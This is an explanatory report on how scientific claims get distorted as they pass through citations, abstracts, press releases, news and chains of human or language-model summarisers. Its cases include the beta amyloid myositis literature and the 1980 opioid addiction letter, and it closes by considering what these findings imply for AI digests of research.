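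One explanation is that authors repeat one another. An author may learn about paper A from paper B and then cite only A. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* calls this an invisible triangular citation, because the reference list looks the same as if the author had started from A. Any mistake in B can then appear in the new paper with a citation to A. In *Protein Intake and Resistance Training Across Clinical Populations*, researchers report that a 2026 review credited a study with finding more age-related muscle loss at a certain level of protein intake. The study had used that level only to describe its participants. By the time the researchers noticed, other writers had begun to repeat the figure.

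*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether this happens generally. It used a program to score 13 million pairs of sentences on how faithfully the citing sentence reported the original finding. When an intermediate paper had reported the original poorly, later papers that cited both reported it even less faithfully. This was a comparison of existing papers, not an experiment, so authors in one field might have shared a misunderstanding without copying it. A program also misjudges some sentences that an expert would judge correctly. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if authors took their account of a source from each other.

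### How a claim about beta amyloid became accepted

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009), a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, traced one such claim about the muscle disease sporadic inclusion body myositis through fifteen years of papers. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produced beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damaged the fibres. At least 200 articles had stated this as likely or established.

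Greenberg searched PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and found 766 English-language papers that might discuss the protein or its precursors in muscle disease. He read them and kept the 242 that made a statement about the claim. He copied out each statement and its supporting references, and sorted the papers into those with original data on patients' muscle, reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and others. He then mapped the 675 citations between the papers as a network, classing 636 as supportive of the claim, 21 as critical and 18 as neutral. A colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

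Greenberg next ranked the papers by how much authority other papers' citations gave them, using a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. The ten highest-ranked papers all presented the claim as true, but only four contained data on whether the protein was present in patients' muscle. All four came from a single laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The four papers did not report how many muscle fibres were affected, and the chemicals used in their tests could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

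Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Researchers at three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients each had five or fewer, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the four authorities. Its researchers had found the precursor molecules in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease they examined, so the molecules were not specific to myositis.

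#### Citation bias

Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% were to the four supportive ones and 6% to the six critical ones, a pattern Greenberg calls *citation bias*. The laboratory's reputation cannot explain it, because other authors cited its supportive papers and neglected its critical ones. Its own members did the same, citing other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times but never their own finding that the protein came from immune cells invading the muscle. Authors stopped mentioning the critical results even though no one had refuted them.

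The omission also helped justify later experiments. Researchers engineered animals and cells to overproduce the precursor protein and presented them as models of the disease. This made sense only if patients' muscles also overproduced the protein. In 17 papers on these models, 31 of the 32 citations to patient data were to the four supportive papers.

Greenberg ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings if its authors could have known about them. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities too. This was nearly inevitable, because more citations raise a paper's rank, but it shows that the apparent agreement depended on the missing citations.

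Authors can drop contrary findings without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls that in talks she regularly cited three twin studies that had found a strong genetic contribution to children's language disorders. When she came to write a review, she realised that for a year or two she had left out a fourth study with very different results, even though she knew it well and had collaborated with its authors. Someone who hears only the talks cannot tell that a study is missing. Audits of quotation errors do not detect such omissions, because every citation that is given may be accurate.

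#### Amplification by papers without data

Greenberg's second mechanism is *amplification*, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold. The number of supportive citation paths, meaning chains of citations from one paper to another, grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 critical paths.

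Reviews were the main reason the network had so many paths. If a review cites four data papers and twenty later papers cite the review, those 24 citations create 80 paths from a later paper to the data. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. The path count therefore exaggerates how much support the claim had, because the same few citations recur in thousands of paths. It is a better measure of exposure, because almost any author who followed the references would reach a review by that group, and no review mentioned the data critical of the claim.

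Claims with no data behind them have spread through similar chains. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it and had not been peer reviewed. The estimate appeared in 76 academic articles, sometimes with the number or its context changed, and 37 times in popular media. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) reviewed the literature on the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioid painkillers may really be suffering from undertreated pain. It counted 224 articles discussing "pseudoaddiction" by 2014, 25 years after the concept was introduced, and found that none had tested it empirically.

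#### Invention

Greenberg uses the term *invention* for several ways in which citing a source creates a fact that the source does not contain. In the best example, the laboratory had suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this suggestion as support for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage in the muscle fibres. Nobody had done a new experiment in between, so citation alone had turned a hypothesis into a fact. Across the literature, 27 papers made some version of this claim and supported it with 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss when the deposits appear.

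In other cases authors reversed the meaning of a result. One team had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and within ten years those three citations were part of 7,848 chains of citations supporting it. Authors also listed conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which implied that reviewers had examined the methods and data.

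Greenberg obtained nine successful applications for US government research grants under freedom of information law, out of 27 he requested. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention. In one, the applicants justified their focus on beta amyloid by stating that it accumulates early in the disease, but the two papers they cited had called this only possible or likely.

Greenberg tested how specialists cited the claim, not whether it was true. He worked on the same disease, and another reader might classify some statements differently. He chose the claim because it mattered to patient care and many specialists seemed to accept it. A citation network for a single claim cannot show how common such distortions are, but it can show how a field comes to agree without weighing the contrary evidence. Greenberg suspects an *information cascade*, in which people go along with the prevailing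 view instead of relying on what they know themselves. He points out that researchers have practical reasons to join in, since journals prefer positive results and funders expect a hypothesis grounded in published work. Negative results had no comparable means of spreading, and even the scientists who had found them almost never mentioned them again.

### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

The best-known case of a misused source is a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. They did not say how long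 the patients had taken the drugs or whether anyone had followed them after they went home.

In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and colleagues examined every citation of the letter they could find. It had been cited 608 times by the end of March 2017, whereas eleven other letters from the same weeks had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently classified how each citing article presented the letter's findings. In 439 articles (72.2%), the authors cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8%), they did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

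An article could count towards either percentage without being wrong. It could accurately cite the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among hospital patients, or cite it for another reason without describing the patients. But at least 322 of the 608 citing articles (439 + 491 − 608), more than half, cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning the most important limit, that the patients were in hospital.

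The limit mattered because doctors increasingly prescribed opioids to people living at home with lasting pain, and a few days of treatment on a ward shows little about what happens over months. Some authors not only left out the setting but also misstated the result. CBS News quoted one citing article whose authors wrote that such pain patients were "literally at no risk for addiction", although Porter and Jick had reported four cases.

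According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, sixteen years after its publication, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came onto the market. This timing suggests that the letter had become useful to people making a new argument. Leung and colleagues found that supportive citations later became much less common, so researchers did eventually correct the error, though it took decades.

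### Mistakes in reports of the mistakes

Several reports of these two investigations into careless citation contain errors of the same kind. In a 2009 post on Greenberg's findings, The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, said the claim was about muscle damage in Alzheimer's patients. The claim was actually about patients with inclusion body myositis, and Greenberg mentioned Alzheimer's disease only to explain where beta amyloid usually accumulates.

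Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citations had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, a review for specialists, turned this into a statement that the letter and its citations had made "a seminal contribution" to the crisis. This is *certainty inflation*, rewriting a hedged claim so that it sounds more certain than the source. A digest for doctors went further in its title, *How A 5-Sentence NEJM Letter Caused the Opioid Epidemic*. It also reported that authors had cited the letter more than 600 times to support prescribing opioids. Leung and colleagues had counted 439 supportive citations, and the 600 included the neutral and critical ones.

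*The opioid epidemic*, an article on how opioids reach the brain, states that only four of the 11,882 patients in Porter and Jick's letter had a well-documented addiction after leaving hospital. The letter reported nothing about the patients after discharge, which is one of the main reasons for not relying on its figure. The added detail makes the evidence look stronger by implying that the letter covered that period.

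These are selected examples, so they don't show how often people misreport a correction, but they do show that a paper exposing a misquotation can itself be misreported. Readers who learn about the opioid letter from a digest may correctly stop trusting the letter but still come away with an exaggerated idea of what Leung and colleagues found.

### Citing papers after their retraction

A *retraction* is a journal's public notice that a paper is no longer reliable, for example because of fraud or a serious mistake. Journals post the notice with the paper, so an author who opens the current online version should see it. Retractions are therefore another way to check whether authors look at their sources.

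*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) is the largest study of this kind. Hsiao and Schneider searched a large collection of biomedical articles for passages citing 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed. Of the 13,252 passages published after the retraction, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Retracted papers were also cited in much the same parts of articles as they had been before retraction, so citing authors do not seem to have started treating them as cautionary examples. Citations of old retracted papers did eventually die out.

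Some of these authors may have finished writing before the retraction appeared, and others may have read the paper earlier and kept a copy without the notice. So we can't assume that the 94.6% who did not mention the retraction never opened the paper. But few of them can have checked the journal's page shortly before publication.

For *Post retraction citations in context*, Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017) read 238 recent documents that cited retracted articles. Although an author can cite a retracted article for a harmless point or to disagree with it, the great majority of these documents cited the articles approvingly, including some retracted because of invented data. The sample represents the most persistent cases, because Bar-Ilan and Halevi picked only retracted articles that were still gathering more than ten citations in about a year.

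Claims that retraction has no effect on citations need more caution. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of a set of retracted articles received more citations after retraction than before, and that the totals kept rising. But a running total can only rise, and an article retracted soon after publication has had little time to be cited before retraction. To measure the effect of retraction, researchers would have to compare these articles with similar unretracted ones.

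### Whether distorted citations harmed patients

All of these studies measured what authors wrote. There is much less evidence that the errors changed medical decisions, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that little is firmly known about the consequences. Their closest evidence is an earlier audit by Baethge, in which 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible. A paper with a wrong citation may still report a sound experiment. In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge suggested that scientific progress might depend more on ingenuity and persistence than on accurate references to earlier work.

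In the beta amyloid case, applicants used some of the misquoted claims to justify their plans in the nine grant applications, and the US government funded all nine. Greenberg did not show that the reviewers would have refused them without those claims, or that patients missed a better treatment as a result.

The opioid letter has the most serious alleged consequences. Leung and colleagues reported more than 183,000 US deaths from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015, and wrote that the crisis arose partly because doctors heard that the risk of addiction was low. David Juurlink, who led their analysis, went further, telling CBS News that the letter was the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers persuade front-line doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017) were more cautious in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*. They thought it unlikely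 that the letter by itself had a profound effect on clinical care, and treated it as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors.

*The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence* examined internal company records and found that companies used scientific articles on opioids in presentations to their sales staff. Official guidelines and industry-funded courses for doctors also cited such articles. A doctor could therefore absorb a misquoted result without reading the paper that misquoted it. This makes it plausible that the letter influenced prescribing, but it also makes the letter's own contribution hard to isolate. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Nobody has measured how many prescriptions doctors would have written if the company had made the same assurances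 without citing the letter.

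## When readers rely on abstracts and press releases

People who cite or act on a paper without opening it have often read its abstract, the short summary printed above the text. The abstract is the closest older counterpart of an AI digest. It is brief and fluent, it is usually free even when the paper is not, and many readers go no further. Unlike an AI digest, it comes from the people who did the study, and editors and reviewers can compare it with the full text. Errors in abstracts therefore show how digests can mislead even under favourable conditions.

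### What researchers and doctors admit to reading

Surveys provide direct reports of the habits inferred from page numbers in the misprint studies. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, roughly 20% of respondents admitted copying other people's citations in the last three years to give the impression that they had consulted a source. About 22% considered this only somewhat problematic or not problematic at all.

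The 20% is far below Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that authors had copied about 80% of citations to famous physics papers, but the survey counts people who did it at least once, while the estimate counts citations. The Norwegian question also describes an intention to mislead. Felten, who looked up publication details after reading, could truthfully answer no, and so could somebody who had read only the abstract and thought that counted as consulting the source.

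*Citation Ethics* (Bruton, Macchione and colleagues, 2024) asked 257 federally funded US researchers which citation norms they endorsed and how they and their peers behaved. The respondents admitted falling short of their own standards but rated their conduct as much better than their peers'. Unless unusually careful researchers answered the survey, they were overrating themselves or underrating their peers. Greater experience did not always go with better practice. *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019), which studied habits such as selective reading and citing at second hand, also found no clear relationship with experience.

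Questions about particular citations leave less room for vague answers. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two items in their own reference list. Of these, 9,380 replied, covering 17,154 references. Excluding self-citations, 54% of the references had at most a minor influence on the citing paper, such as an extra sentence in the discussion. Researchers may still have read some of these closely, since someone can study a paper and use it for one sentence. But they have little reason to spend an hour reading a paper they need for only one sentence, so they are most tempted to rely on the abstract for these citations.

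Authors knew a reference less well when a co-author had added it, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They knew highly cited papers slightly better than obscure ones. This is consistent with Simkin and Roychowdhury's view that authors copy references to famous papers more often, because people can learn what a famous paper contains from lectures and reviews.

Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether respondents were trying to look good. They showed a random 15% how often other papers had cited the reference, and this did not measurably change how much influence the respondents reported. This suggests that respondents weren't exaggerating the influence of prestigious work, but it doesn't show that they were candid about papers they had barely opened.

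Clinicians often read only the abstract because they have less time for reading than researchers and more trouble getting access to papers, according to *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019). In one group of 286 Japanese primary care doctors, 174 (61%) reported reading at least five abstracts in the past month. All had volunteered for a study about research papers, and only 11% of those invited had responded, so most doctors probably read fewer abstracts.

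Surveys like these can show that relying on abstracts is common and that many people see little wrong with it. Their percentages are more likely to be too low than too high, because few people would falsely admit to taking a shortcut. The harm from this habit depends on how good the abstracts are.

### How often abstracts disagree with their papers

The simplest test is whether the facts in an abstract match those in the paper. *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) examined 44 articles from each of six leading general medical journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner checked every number and other piece of information in each abstract against the paper's text, tables and figures. An abstract counted as deficient if any item differed from the paper, other than by correct rounding,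 or did not appear there.

Of 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient, meaning they contained data that conflicted with the paper or did not appear in it. The rate ranged from 18% to 68% across journals. Fifty abstracts had only conflicting data, 29 had only data missing from the paper, and 25 had both. A second examiner checked 42 of the articles and agreed with the first on 38.

Many of the discrepancies were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when the researchers had approached 44 in a row and 42 had agreed to take part. Others were serious, such as an abstract that gave 15-year survival as 48% when the figure in the paper was 58%. Pitkin and colleagues did not report how many were trivial and how many were serious, so the 39% measures carelessness more than how often a reader would be misled. They also did not check whether the abstracts left out important findings,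 which may matter more.

A later review, *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017), collected 17 studies and found a median inconsistency of 39%, with a range from 4% to 78%. It gives only limited support to the earlier figure because 11 of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, often years later. Researchers may recruit more patients or redo their analysis in that time, so the abstract could have been accurate when they wrote it. Inconsistencies were also more likely when the gap was longer. The review's median of 19% for major inconsistencies comes from four studies, all of conference abstracts, so it does not apply to the abstract printed above a finished paper.

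One of the six studies that compared abstracts with their papers covered 400 articles in eight psychology journals. It used nearly the same definition of a deficient abstract as Pitkin and colleagues but found only 13% deficient, with a range of 8% to 18% between journals. The worst psychology journal did about as well as the best medical one. This may be because medical abstracts contain more numbers to get wrong. Readers of abstracts can expect some wrong details, but the rate varies by field.

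### Spin in abstracts

An abstract can give a false impression even when all its numbers match the paper. *Spin* is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than its data show. It is easiest to recognise in randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Before a trial begins, researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, such as survival after one year, by which they will judge the treatment. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that outcome, the result is statistically non-significant and the trial has not shown that the treatment works.

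In a 2010 *JAMA* paper, the French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her team examined 72 trials of this kind, all published in December 2006. According to Li and colleagues, Boutron's team counted three practices as spin: focusing on a different result that was significant, treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, and claiming a benefit despite the non-significant result. They found spin in the results section of 38% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58%. For example, the abstract for a hypothetical cancer drug that failed to prolong life might end with the true statement that the drug was well tolerated and shrank tumours in younger patients.

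The 58% is not the rate for abstracts in general, because Boutron's team chose trials with disappointing results, whose authors had the most reason to look for something better to report. Other samples give lower figures. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found that one third of the articles claiming a treatment was effective overstated its effectiveness in the abstract's conclusion. All these rates depend on judgement, since careful readers can disagree about when emphasis becomes distortion.

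### Whether spin changes what readers believe

Researchers have counted spin much more often than they have tested its effects. The systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* included 35 reports, and only two of them looked at how spin affected readers' interpretation.

One of these was a randomised trial that Boutron's team published in 2014. They selected abstracts of cancer trials that had a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one to remove the spin. Then they randomly gave 300 clinicians either an original or a rewritten abstract and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the mean rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. (The same news report gets the design backwards, describing spin that the team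 had added to clean abstracts.)

The difference of 0.71 points is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. But the participants ran trials, wrote them up or reviewed grant applications, and should have been hard to mislead. Those who read the version with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they seem to have sensed a weakness and still given the treatment more credit. They were also more interested in reading the full paper, which could have corrected the impression, but they might not have gone on to read it.

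A Japanese trial with primary care doctors found no such effect. Tsujimoto and colleagues chose four abstracts with overstated conclusions and randomly gave each of 567 doctors a version with or without the overstatement. Estimates of the treatment's effect did not differ significantly between the two versions. The doctors did notice the overstatement, rating those conclusions about one point less valid on a scale from 0 to 10.

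The trials may have produced conflicting results because they handled incomplete reporting of the primary outcome differently. When an abstract in the Japanese trial did not properly report that outcome, the researchers added the missing information, so every doctor could compare the conclusion with the result it was supposed to rest on. In the 2014 trial, incomplete reporting of the primary outcome was one of the forms of spin. Leaving out the main result may therefore mislead doctors more than praising the treatment too warmly. But the participants and medical topics also differed, and only a trial that varied the omission and the wording separately could settle this.

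Of the 286 Japanese doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 (44%) accepted it, giving it a validity score of 5 or more, even though the abstract also reported the main result. Doctors who had led clinical research did better, with 67% scoring it below 5 compared with 49% of the others. But they were also less likely to rate the sound abstracts as valid (47 of 94, or 50%, compared with 112 of 187, or 60%), so part of their advantage came from being more suspicious of abstracts in general. Neither attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine nor reading more abstracts made a detectable difference.

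Doctors who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept the overstatement. The paper's abstract reports this correctly, but one sentence in the discussion states the reverse, that long-practising doctors assessed the abstracts "more properly". Someone who read only that sentence would be worse informed than someone who had stopped at the abstract.

Spin changed patients' answers much more than it had changed the cancer specialists'. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues tested 30 news stories about drugs on 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers. Ten stories covered laboratory or animal studies, ten covered early trials without random assignment, and ten covered large randomised trials. Each participant read one story, with or without spin, and answered nearly the same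 question as the specialists.

| Readers | Text | Mean rating with spin | Mean rating without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer researchers and clinicians | Abstracts of randomised trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Patients and caregivers | News of laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Patients and caregivers | News of early, non-randomised trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Patients and caregivers | News of later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

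Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians are better at interpreting research and that abstracts contain less spin and more data than news stories. The way they prepared the stories probably also widened the gap. They picked widely shared studies and, where several news stories about a study had spin, used the one with the most. For the comparison versions, they removed the spin and added warnings. Readers of the corrected stories about animal studies, for instance, learned that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. That nearly answers the question participants were then asked. The trials therefore measure the difference between a badly slanted story and one with explicit warnings, which is larger than the effect of the slant alone.

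The team invited 80,763 people to get its 900 participants, most of whom were women over 50. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but the size of the effect may differ in other groups. More than half of the participants relied on health news when making health decisions, but the team recorded only what they thought immediately after reading, so we don't know whether the slant would have changed their decisions.

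### From the abstract to the press release and the news

Most people hear about a study from the news rather than its abstract, and journalists often base their reports on a press release. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compared all three texts for 41 randomised trials and found spin in 17 abstracts (41%), 19 press releases (46%) and 21 sets of news reports (51%).

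The totals rise only slightly from one step to the next because most of the spin started in the abstracts. For 16 of the 17 abstracts with spin, the press release and the news had the same spin. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin led to press releases with spin, and the news repeated it each time. These 19 trials make up most of the 21 with spin in the news. Journalists rarely added spin and almost never removed it. When assessors judged the treatments from the news alone, they overestimated the benefit in 10 of the 41 cases.

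Forty-one trials are a small sample, and all of them had press releases, so somebody wanted to publicise them. Coverage of medical research in general may be worse. Boutron and colleagues cite another study, *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, which found spin in 88% of the stories it assessed from three national editions of Google's health news. It did not examine whether the spin started with the journalists or with the published articles.

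Boutron and colleagues also mention an analysis of 534 press releases that, by their account, found the press release to be the main source of spin in the news. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 41 trials, because "source" can mean either the text the journalist used or the text in which the claim first appeared. A journalist may take a claim from a press release after the press officer took it from the abstract.

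Neither comparison proves that the press release caused the exaggeration in the news. The two texts may resemble each other because both reflect the same paper. A scientist who oversells a result in the abstract will probably also oversell it to the press officer and to any journalist who phones. Some journalists read the abstract themselves. The subject also matters, since everyone who writes about a possible cure for a common disease is likely to be enthusiastic. In the 41-trial comparison, small trials had spin in the news about twice as often as larger ones (68% against 32%), which could be because writers at every stage are more inclined to exaggerate small trials. In all these cases, the news might have been just as exaggerated even if the press release had been more careful.

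The three cases in which the abstract had no spin are better evidence that press offices add spin, because it cannot have come from the abstract. But three cases are very few, and an enthusiastic researcher could have supplied the spin to both the press officer and the journalists.

Random assignment would separate these explanations. If press offices toned down a randomly chosen half of their releases, the two halves would have similar studies, subjects and scientists on average. A clear difference in the resulting news would then have to come from the wording of the releases. The same design could test whether journalists ignore the more cautious releases. If they do, press officers have a reason to keep exaggerating.

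### What carries over to AI digests

Readers of an AI digest, like readers of an abstract, see the conclusion without the evidence they would need to question it. The trials with clinicians and patients suggest that the slant of a text can affect readers' judgement. An AI digest can also repeat slant from its source. If a language model accurately summarises an abstract that omits the study's primary outcome, the summary can still mislead readers about the study.

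A model that receives the full paper could do better than the press officers and journalists who wrote about the 41 trials. It can report the primary result next to the authors' conclusion, which would remove much of the effect of an overstatement if the Japanese trial is a guide. The model also has no career that depends on the drug working. Audits are needed to find out whether AI products use the full text this way, since the research on abstracts doesn't test it.

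The methods for correcting abstracts do not transfer easily to AI digests. Pitkin and a colleague found in an earlier trial that giving authors specific instructions about accuracy did not improve their abstracts. According to *The Need for Concrete Improvement*, an editorial in *JAMA*, the journal responded by editing the abstract of every accepted article against a list of quality criteria, starting with its first issue of 1998. This works because an abstract is one fixed text with named authors. A search engine's digest reaches the reader seconds after the question, so no editor can compare it with the paper first.

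## Experiments that pass a text along a chain

Someone who compares a news story with the study behind it sees only the first and last versions of a text that several writers may have reworked. In a *transmission chain* experiment, researchers keep every version, so they can see at which step a fact was lost or added. The first participant receives a text and passes on a version of it, and each later participant sees only the previous version. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, credit the psychologist Frederic Bartlett with introducing this design in 1932.

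In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read news articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. The speakers also added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Losses were heaviest at the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at every step.

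Different chains lost different facts. On average, 53% of what one chain contained at the first step was missing from any other chain, rising to 87% by the tenth. But the tone tended to shift the same way across chains, because statements about triclosan's harms lasted longer than statements about its benefits. Speakers who considered it dangerous were somewhat more likely to drop the reassuring statements, and listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard. People near the end could therefore become alarmed without hearing the facts. However, these participants were talking from memory, whereas a digest writer has the text in front of them.

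### Shortening medical abstracts step by step

A digest at the end of a chain could lose information because it is shorter than the source or because it is several steps away from it. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated these two explanations in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They chose 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid online workers to shorten them to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and 64, roughly the length of a headline. Each worker in a chain saw only the previous summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract. If a chain summary is worse than a direct summary of equal length, the intermediate steps caused the difference.

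For every abstract, the team collected eight chains, and eight direct summaries at each length. They listed each abstract's facts about the participants, treatment, outcomes and conclusion. Three workers then judged whether a summary stated each fact fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. The workers did not fully agree in a third of cases, so the researchers also reviewed the judgements.

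The conclusion was affected most. Chain summaries stated it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Less important details took its place. At 64 characters, facts about the participants made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains, and conclusions only 4%. In the direct summaries, the figures were 14% and 13%. A worker who sees only a summary probably finds it harder to tell which remaining details mattered to the study.

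Workers also introduced errors. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, a worker mistyped the number of women in the study, and the final summary contradicted the abstract's conclusion. The shorter the texts got, the more chain and direct summaries differed in how often they contained such contradictions.

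An intermediate summary can also help. When the previous worker had written the best of the eight summaries, the next version preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as a direct summary did. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that 500 characters of plain language are easier to condense than 2,000 characters of jargon. Even then, the chains were worse at preserving the conclusion and what the treatment was. Workers who knew more about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarised the abstract, but this made no significant difference when they summarised someone else's summary. A search engine's model that finds only a news story about a study may be limited in the same way.

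### The first chains of language models

Researchers have since replaced the people in these chains with language models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the text was about a bus that was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock and causing an explosion. Texts that passed through French, German or Dutch lost their facts much more slowly.

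Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with several older models, including GPT-3.5. In each chain, the models had to either rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Texts that started out very different tended to become more alike in features such as how positive or rude they were. This tendency was stronger when the instructions were looser. The texts after many steps often differed from those after one step, so testing a single rewrite can miss a small bias that builds up.

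However, chains do not always converge. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that repeated rephrasing can settle into a few recurring sentences or keep producing new ones. This depends partly on the starting sentence and partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

### Readers' judgements after 100 relays

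In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and tested the results on human readers. At each step, the model received the previous text and an instruction to share "the important parts of this information" with the next AI agent. It kept no memory of earlier steps. After 100 relays, it rewrote the text once more for a human reader. They repeated the whole chain 100 times for each starting text.

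One of these was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. It contained 26 details that the researchers could track, such as names, dates, amounts and quotations. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived, in a text that had shrunk to about 50 words. Almost all the losses came in the first 20 relays. The city's name always survived, but most of the percentages and quotations did not.

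Differences of opinion also faded. Another text described three views on how much personal data organisations should collect. After 100 relays, keyword counts detected an average of fewer than one of the three, and 41% of the final texts no longer mentioned that every approach has drawbacks. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed texts that each contained four arguments about a policy. The arguments they had classed as strong kept 25% of their content, compared with 14% for the weak ones. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally, but a minor objection, even a valid one, was less likely to reach the reader. When the researchers relayed each argument separately, its strength mattered much less.

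About 200 people took the reading test for each topic, and each saw either original or relayed text. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Only 1% of those who read the relayed version could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. Readers also rated the relayed text on personal data lower for presenting several perspectives fairly (4.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.90 for the original).

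The credibility ratings are for different texts, about artificial sweeteners and weight. Ghafouri and Ferrara prepared ten versions that made the same claims with different degrees of confidence, from very hesitant to extremely assertive. Relaying brought all ten to nearly the same moderate level of confidence. Readers rated the relayed version as more credible than the original for both a hesitant text (4.42 against 3.78 out of 7) and an assertive one (4.31 against 3.42). They also found the relayed texts more trustworthy and more convincing. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe such texts as more polished, which seems to be their interpretation of these ratings.

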